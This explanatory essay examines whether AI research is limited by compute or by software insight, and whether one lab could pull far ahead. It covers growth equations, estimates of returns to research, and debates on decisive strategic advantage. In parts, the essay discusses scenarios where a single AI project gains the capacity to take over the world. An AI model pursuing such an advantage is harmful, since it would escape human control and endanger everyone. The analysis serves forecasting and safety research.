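# Compute-bound and software-bound AI progress, and whether one lab could pull away from its rivals

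## What is the dispute, and why does it bear on whether one lab could pull away?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research needs ideas and computers to test them on. Leading AI companies, usually called labs, now use their own models to write code and help with experiments, so a better model can help build the next one. The literature calls this loop recursive self-improvement. Researchers disagree about whether ideas or computers are the bottleneck, and the answer affects whether one lab could pull away from its rivals. A lab with a slightly better model gains little from it if computers are the bottleneck and its rivals own similar machines. If ideas are the bottleneck, that lab might use its model to find the next improvements sooner and pull away.

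Few companies are in a position to pull away. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, counted two or perhaps three labs with the best models and the resources to build their successors. Lambert accepts that models have become central to their own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

### The three uses of compute, and software progress

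"Compute" means computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or in the chips that perform them. Labs use it in three ways.

Training compute is used to produce the model that a lab releases. To train the model behind a phone chatbot, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting its internal numbers. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether it helps to show a model easy texts before hard ones trains two small models, one each way, compares them, and probably discards both. Inference compute is used to run a trained model. Asking a chatbot to shorten an email uses a little of it, and running thousands of copies of a model to do a lab's own research uses a great deal.

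The three uses compete because a chip running an AI researcher cannot test that researcher's idea at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to the search for better algorithms. Either could run short, and so could human labour if AI systems can do some parts of research but lack the judgement for others.

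Software progress means all improvement in AI that does not come from more or better hardware. It comes from better training methods, better data and better ways of running a finished model. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings, or one roughly every nine months. The figure covers only how well a model predicts text at the level of one small, old system. It leaves out gains in what models can do for their users, and some methods help large models much more than small ones, so the pace at the frontier may differ.

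### Two conditionals

Research is compute-bound when having more or cleverer researchers does little to speed it up unless compute also grows. Similarly, in a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps somewhat but a tenth hardly helps at all. The first position in the dispute is that if AI research is compute-bound, labs with similar hardware stay close together, even when one has much better AI researchers.

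Suppose two labs each have enough chips for a hundred serious trial runs a month, and one of them acquires AI researchers that produce a plausible new idea every minute. That lab can still complete only a hundred runs a month, so most of the ideas go untested. It does benefit, because better researchers choose more promising ideas to test and waste fewer runs on bugs. One of the main disagreements is over how far good judgement can replace trial runs. On the compute-bound view, it can do so only up to a point, so a rival with the same number of chips never falls far behind.

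Research is software-bound when insight and research labour set its pace, so better AI researchers can speed it up without more hardware. The second position is that, if AI research is software-bound, a lead can compound. If a lab finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, it can use the chips it already owns to train a better model or run twice as many copies of its present one. Either option gives it more research effort, so its next discovery comes sooner, while a rival with identical chips and the old method continues at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms faster.

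The loop can exist without progress accelerating. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the added difficulty absorbs the extra research effort and growth slows, even if hardware is not a constraint. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the extra effort outweighs the added difficulty, which economists can write as an exact condition.

Different parts of AI research can also fall on different sides of the dispute. An engineer who wants to make a model run faster can test a change in minutes on a few chips, but a researcher with a new training method whose benefit appears only in very large models has to wait for a very large run. Lambert says AI agents do well when they have a single number to optimise, whereas the best human researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. If he is right, a lab could have a great deal of automated research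 labour and still be short of the kind that matters most.

### The crowded world, and two meanings of "ahead"

Much of the concern about a runaway lab comes from the thought that a single AI, or the people who control it, might overpower everyone else. One reply, the crowded-world argument, is that no single AI could take over because many others of similar strength would exist.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described the version he kept hearing from colleagues. In this version, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The leader will therefore always face rivals that are only slightly less powerful, and coalitions of them will offset its advantage.

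This argument depends on the word "slightly". Rivals can hold a leader in check, by defending themselves or by joining forces, while the leader's systems are only modestly better than theirs. Once the gap is large, outnumbering the leader no longer helps. Kokotajlo gives the example of iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks that in such transitions one ship of the new type could have beaten whole fleets of the old. The argument therefore assumes that the leader's advantage stays modest, and whether it does depends on the dispute over compute. Compute-bound research would tend to keep the advantage modest, but a strong software feedback loop might not.

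The answer also depends on what "ahead" means. A time lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's at the same moment. When progress is steady, the two rise and fall together, and people use them interchangeably. When the pace changes, the capability lead can change even if the time lead stays the same. If a lab is six months ahead while algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, its methods are about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress then ran ten times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the leader's methods would be about a hundred times as efficient. The labs could therefore be only months apart even though one is far more capable than the rest.

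Kokotajlo based his answer to the crowded-world argument on this conversion. He started from a forecast, which he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. At ten to a hundred times the speed, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years. He considered a lead of that size attainable, and it does not require the leader to out-innovate everyone else combined. If every project can use what the others publish but also keeps some discoveries to itself, the project with the most private discoveries is ahead, and its lead grows as long as it adds to them fastest.

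The conversion from time to capability is sound, but the assumption that the time lead lasts as research accelerates is weaker. Kokotajlo supposed that leaks and spying would not become ten times faster just because research did, though he said he was not particularly confident of this. His analogy also leaves out the fact that a thirty-year lead in the industrial era included factories, railways and ships, whereas a lab that is ahead only in algorithms has the same machines as its rivals. Kokotajlo later concluded that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means "decisive strategic advantage", the capacity to take over the world).

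### How the dispute arose, 1965 to 2018

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965, before any system could carry it out. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the process even after machines had taken over all the research.

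Even if Good was right about the speed, a further argument is needed to show that one machine or one project would end up on top. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fought over that step in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in capability.)

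Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked why this had not happened to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and was explicitly trying to build tools that would help it build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

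Yudkowsky replied that the history of human tools is a poor guide, because the human brain stayed the same throughout. He argued that once AI does the research, the research improves the AI doing it. He asked Hanson to imagine that chip designers had themselves been running on the latest chips for fifty years, and thought it silly to suppose that chips would have improved only as fast as they did. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder to find whoever is looking. Today's disagreement about the returns to software research is much the same, except that both sides now have data to argue from.

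Hanson also listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when resources are unequal or when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. In his account, the leader's advantage shrank with each past jump. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through neighbours copying them, and the regions that industrialised first gained only a moderate advantage. Because information had come to leak more easily over time, he expected the next jump to be worldwide rather than local.

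In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects of the day shared little code, much as separate species don't share genes. He pictured a small team with a few deep insights and "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson gave that scenario a small chance, but thought it worth some people's time. The present industry doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture well, because leading AI work now uses some of the most expensive computing facilities in the world. It doesn't fit Hanson's well either, because two or three companies lead the field, rather than a broad economy of contributors.

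In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI takes compared with the usual gap between competitors. If the transition takes days or weeks, he reasoned, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, Bostrom put the gap between the first superpower and the second at between one month and five years.

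In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued against the assumption of a sudden transition. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already change the world almost as much. On this view, no lab would surprise an unprepared world with a finished superintelligence. Christiano called this takeoff "slow" only in a relative sense, meaning that the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as continuing Hanson's side of the 2008 debate.

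Even if the field as a whole progresses smoothly, one lab could be far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument and still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

### What the two conditionals take for granted

The argument that rivals stay close when progress is compute-bound depends on an often unstated premise, that they have similar hardware. Whether they do is an empirical question, and even if they start out equal, they may not stay equal. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, modelled two competing economies and found that a leader could entrench itself without any self-improving AI, because wide use of its systems yielded data for improving them and money for more infrastructure. In the model, an intelligence explosion was sufficient for lasting dominance but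 not necessary. If the same holds between companies, compute-bound research could favour whichever lab can afford the most chips.

The argument that one lab could pull away if progress is software-bound assumes that the lab's insights stay with it. But a method worth a great deal of compute can be short enough to describe in a few pages, or for an employee to remember and take to another lab. If rivals learn of each discovery within weeks, the feedback loop operates at every lab, and they will probably accelerate together. To pull away through software, a lab must make new discoveries faster than its rivals catch up with its earlier ones.

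## When does AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware?

To work out whether AI's extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, most researchers start from an equation that the economist Jones devised for whole economies in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier models had predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, since their researchers had multiplied while growth rates barely changed.

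### The growth equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The rest depends on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually set it lower, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. Two teams may test the same change to a training method, and the second result adds little. Some work also can't be split up, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about half.

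The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.5, the team's percentage rate of improvement falls by about 30 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

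A lab can make up for this by adding researchers. With λ = 0.6, keeping the same pace after each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research effort if β = 0.5, and about 2.4 times as much if β = 0.75. As long as humans do the research, steady progress requires a growing workforce, which is why Jones concluded that an economy's long-run growth rate depends on such things as population growth.

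### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose copies of a model do all the research. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies the lab's chips can run, so research effort R grows in proportion to A.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy model in which each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers. The model starts with one researcher that writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the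 one before, because the workforce has also doubled.

The growth equation gives the same dividing line. Putting a multiple of A in place of R and collecting the powers of A gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that includes the fixed amount of inference compute. Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate, c · A^(λ−β). The rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

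r = λ/β > 1

At r = 1 progress continues at a steady pace, and below 1 it slows down. In the two cases above, a lab needed 1.8 or 2.4 times as much effort after each doubling. AI supplies twice as much, which is more than enough in the first case (r = 1.2) and too little in the second (r = 0.8).

The same ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time a lab's cumulative research effort doubles. When effort grows steadily, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI has taken over the work.

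The weakest step is the assumption that effort grows in proportion to efficiency. It's reasonable when an improvement reduces the compute needed to run models. But in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that an improvement may instead reduce the compute needed to train them, which gives the lab a better model rather than more copies of the old one. The derivation must then also assume that research effort rises in step with capability, which they call potentially questionable. The true effect could be stronger, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one genius.

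### An example in months

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.93 when β is 0.5, and 1.11 when β is 0.75.

| Time taken, in months | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd doubling | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 5th doubling | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
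| 10th doubling | 3.2 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| All ten | 45 | 60 | 100 |

After a year, efficiency has risen 3.7-fold at r = 0.8 and 4.2-fold at r = 1.2, and an outsider with noisy measurements could hardly tell the two cases apart. The difference grows with time, and the tenth doubling of efficiency takes nearly five times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2. Even at r = 1.2, the pace of progress takes nearly four years to double, and by then efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

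An r slightly above 1 would therefore not put a lab far ahead quickly. Suppose a rival always makes the same discoveries six months after the leader. At r = 1.2, the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the rival's after the first doubling and about 3.5 times as efficient after the tenth. At r = 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.3.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. An r of 1.2 can also come from λ = 1 and β = 0.83, and the tenth doubling then takes 2.1 months instead of 3.2. Chan and colleagues work through a faster case, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers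 more than doubles the speed of progress. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. In the r = 1.2 column of the table, it would take nearly seven years and require a ten-billion-fold rise in efficiency.

Progress can be very fast for a while even when r is below 1, because full automation may suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Forethought roughly estimates that this could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Over these five doublings, efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year, before progress slows to an ordinary pace. A lab that automated its research a year before its rivals could therefore gain a large advantage without any lasting acceleration.

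### Why the curve would not run to infinity

Taken literally, the equation with r = 1.2 gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. One reason to doubt it is that r must eventually fall below 1 as algorithms approach their limits. Another is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because a lab has to design a model, train it and put it to work before that model can help build its successor.

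Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by then. Progress can still accelerate, because each generation can bring a larger gain than the one before. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now take three months or more, about as long as the tenth doubling in the r = 1.2 example. To go faster than that, a lab would have to shorten its training runs, improve models without retraining them, or get more than one doubling out of each generation.

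The equation may also have the wrong form. Forethought defends it partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell for several decades by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. That evidence is indirect because it concerns production rather than research, and Forethought lists this among the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if mistaken. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, whereas growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster.

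### Adding up the feedback loops

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that also covers research shared between humans and AI. They draw the research process as a diagram in which each arrow from one quantity to another has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity changes when the first rises by one per cent and all other inputs stay the same. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates with human labour and compute held fixed.

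Their basic diagram has two loops. The first is the direct effect of today's algorithms on the search for better ones, which is 1−β in Jones's equation. This effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so it can't sustain an acceleration alone. The second is the core feedback loop, which runs through AI capability.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. If one per cent more efficiency makes AI one per cent more capable, and that speeds up the search for improvements by 0.3 per cent, the core loop adds 0.3. The total is 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows. If AI later takes on more of the work and the 0.3 rises to 0.6, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. When AI does all the work and effort is proportional to efficiency, the core loop adds λ. The condition for acceleration is then 1 − β + λ > 1, or equivalently r > 1.

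Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how close labs are to the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. On their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if one extra point on the index raised research effort by 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic, one of the leading labs, reported that AI made them about four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. But 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points, and they expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

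The core loop requires AI to be good only at improving algorithms, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this ability from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. A lab might pull away from its rivals in algorithm design while its models improve much less at other work, such as running a business, perhaps because the data for learning that work is scarce.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also stop soon after it starts if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose producing a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute used by that step cuts the total from 100 units to 75. The next halving saves 12.5 units and the one after that 6.25. The total never falls below 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double, however fast AI improves that step.

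As that step becomes more efficient, each further 1% improvement in it raises overall efficiency by a smaller percentage, so the combined strength of the feedback loops falls. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also begins to speed up work on the other step.

A spurt also ends if the part that AI improves is close to its limit. One example is the kernel, a small program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a lab's kernels are 50 per cent efficient, even perfect code could only double their speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

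Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and less with new architectures (the basic designs of models). If so, automating the easiest parts of AI research may produce spurts of progress rather than a lasting acceleration. During a spurt, one lab could seem to be pulling ahead of the others. But the gain is fixed, so a rival that automated the same steps a few months later would get it too and close most of the gap.

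### Two conditions at once

The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. These definitions differ a little from everyday usage. If a model writes better code for the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency, because the model could already write code.

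The tasks depend on one another, so a lab can't fully make up for neglecting one by doing more of the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), says how far it can. At 0 the lab needs every task in fixed proportions, and values up to 1 allow more flexibility. As the general level of AI technology A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, while the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With compute and human staff fixed, a lasting acceleration requires both

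λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

If η (eta) is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition concerns μ (mu), the speed at which AI takes over the remaining human tasks. This condition is easier to meet when σ is high, because lagging tasks then hold back the others less.

Efficiency gains alone can't speed up research indefinitely if some tasks still need humans. Suppose that AI can perform nine-tenths of research tasks and that its running costs fall almost to zero. The lab moves all its human researchers to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. If the tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, research effort can rise to at most ten times what the humans could supply alone. At Tadepalli's baseline value of σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. Once the lab gets close to that limit, making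 AI cheaper adds almost nothing.

Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do every research task but needs just as much compute to run, the lab still has at most the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. Each newly automated task takes chips away from the others. In Jones's equation, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because both add researchers.

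In the long run, the weaker of the two kinds of progress determines the overall pace. A lab whose models were the first to master some difficult part of research would get a boost, but it would not keep accelerating unless the compute needed to run its models also fell fast enough. A lab whose AI researchers needed very little compute would still depend on its human staff for whatever the AI researchers couldn't do.

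The model represents much better research judgement than any human's, which some forecasters expect to drive an explosion, only as higher efficiency on a task that humans can already do. Humans also keep some share of the tasks at every level of technology, so the model can't describe fully automated research.

Its largest omission is experiment compute, so a lab could meet both conditions and still lack the compute to test most of its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an r above 1 is not enough if research labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute.

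## What do the estimates of returns to software research show?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times research effort doubles. Suppose labs need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance, while their research staff grows 2.4-fold. Efficiency then doubles 1.58 times a year and effort doubles 1.26 times, so r is about 1.25.

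Leading labs publish neither rate, so researchers have either studied older kinds of software for which better records exist or estimated the rates for language models from public data.

### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best records of software progress. The developers of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, estimate how much each change they adopt improves its play. In a 2024 paper, Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the paper, gives an r of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is a little below the threshold of 1, but the true value could well be above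 it.

A test uses computing time as well as a developer's time, so the chess figure may describe what a project gains by running more experiments. A lab with plenty of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would instead want to know what it gains from more researchers.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so each estimate is based on a single data point. They measured effort by counting the people who published relevant work. Forethought lists the central estimates as 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

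Even the chess figure is high compared with research in general. Epoch AI cites r values of 0.25 and 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Returns to computer hardware research have been much higher than returns to software research. Forethought puts the historical r for hardware at about 7, though that may be an overestimate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, used their judgement to adjust the software figures for two effects. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from improvements made after training, such as giving a model tools, and some improvements let a model do new things rather than the same things with less compute. They guessed that each effect could raise r by up to a factor of two, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where compute stays fixed, because compute had been growing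 throughout the periods they studied.

Four later estimates, from three studies, complete the table below. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the returns for image recognition again in 2025. The same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied Epoch AI's statistical method to both image recognition and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli, who collected most of these figures, added a new one in October 2026.

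| Estimate | Method | Central r | Range | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024 | Chess program's gains against tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | History |
| Eth and Davidson at Forethought, 2025 | Judgement from several fields | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed compute | Mostly history |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | History |
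| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition, against papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | History |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models, against papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Earlier language models |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models, against lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Recent, with older data mixed in |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some cover 90 per cent of the probability and others cover 95. Counting rows would also give too much weight to those marked as history, because returns change as a field uses up its easy gains. The record of image recognition since 2012, for example, is weak evidence about a lab that trains language models in 2026.

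### Tadepalli's simulation

Most earlier estimates measured how efficiently labs train models. Tadepalli is more interested in how efficiently labs run them, because that determines how many AI researchers a lab can run on its chips. The main source is an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

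That estimate covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli gave it half the weight and divided the rest equally among three studies of training. One implies that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and another about 2.7-fold. The third, which covers only gains that do not depend on model size, implies growth of about 9 per cent a year. The weighted average is 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and comparing the two rates gives the r of 1.07.

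Leaving out the 9 per cent figure and scaling up the other weights would give an r of about 1.26. But if efficiency growth has been overestimated by even 7 per cent, the true r would be below 1.

The capability condition, which concerns how fast AI takes over research tasks that only humans can currently do, looks easier to meet. Tadepalli estimated it from the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work still left to humans. The resulting capability return is 3.45, and anything above 1 meets the condition.

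This number is uncertain because the 60 per cent depends on how research time is split between short and long tasks. Tadepalli inferred that split from 15 test tasks that each took people more than four hours. When the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, the capability return falls to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws.

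The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, in a model that leaves out experiment compute. Different ranges would give a different share, and Tadepalli stresses that the figure is not the probability that a software intelligence explosion will happen.

The simulation is more informative about which measurement matters most. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

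The range for r, from 0.45 to 2.52, includes both slowing and accelerating progress. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.3 times as long as the one before when r is 0.45, and two-thirds as long when r is 2.52. At the central value of 1.07, each doubling takes about 96 per cent as long as the one before, so efficiency has to double about fifteen times before progress is twice as fast.

### The 15 per cent threshold

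Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a lasting acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than its Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive to meet this threshold.

The threshold follows from two figures. The first is an r of exactly 1, because Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort, counting both people and chips, each triple every year. The second is the 4.5 points or so that each doubling of training compute has historically added to the index. If a gain in efficiency raises the index as much as an equal gain in compute, a year's tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.

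If staff and hardware stop growing, those seven points must triple research effort in a year to keep progress steady, as new staff and chips did before. Each point would have to raise research effort by a little over 15 per cent, since seven such rises compound to roughly a tripling. If each point brings less, progress slows.

The rough estimate of the actual effect, 9 per cent a point, is an average over a 16-point rise that began in February 2025, and it assumes that AI gave Anthropic's engineers no help at the start. It also relies on the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. Research as a whole should gain less than the engineers do, because it also needs compute.

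Even so, the average is below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though they think the effect of each point has been rising.

The threshold is at least as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would exceed it.

### Why the numbers disagree

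The tenfold rate covers every kind of software improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues take it from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. They also cite an estimate of 3.5-fold for the same thing. The threefold rate they used themselves covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in pretraining is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

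Some of the apparent agreement is misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (LLM stands for large language model) compares three similar rates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from prices. But Epoch AI's figure is for training, while the price-based one is for running finished models. Tadepalli takes their similarity as support for combining them. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since a method that reduces training compute need not reduce the cost of running the finished model.

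Prices are especially hard to interpret. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and Tadepalli cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold on particular tests. Dividing the 13-fold rate by the growth of lab staff would give an r of about 3. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. A lab can also use extra compute to train a small model until it matches a larger one. The small model is then cheaper to run, but part of the saving comes from the extra compute rather than from research.

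The other half of the ratio, research effort, is at least as uncertain. Staff figures for the labs usually count everyone, including people who sell products or run offices. If research teams have grown more slowly than total headcount, r is higher than it seems. Counting heads also gives a new graduate the same weight as an experienced research leader. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers, divided by seniority.

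Labs also use ideas developed elsewhere. Researchers at Google devised the transformer, the design behind most language models, and one of its essential parts, the residual connection, came from work on image recognition. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out these researchers. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate instead of the labs' own staff growth rate gives an r of more than 4.

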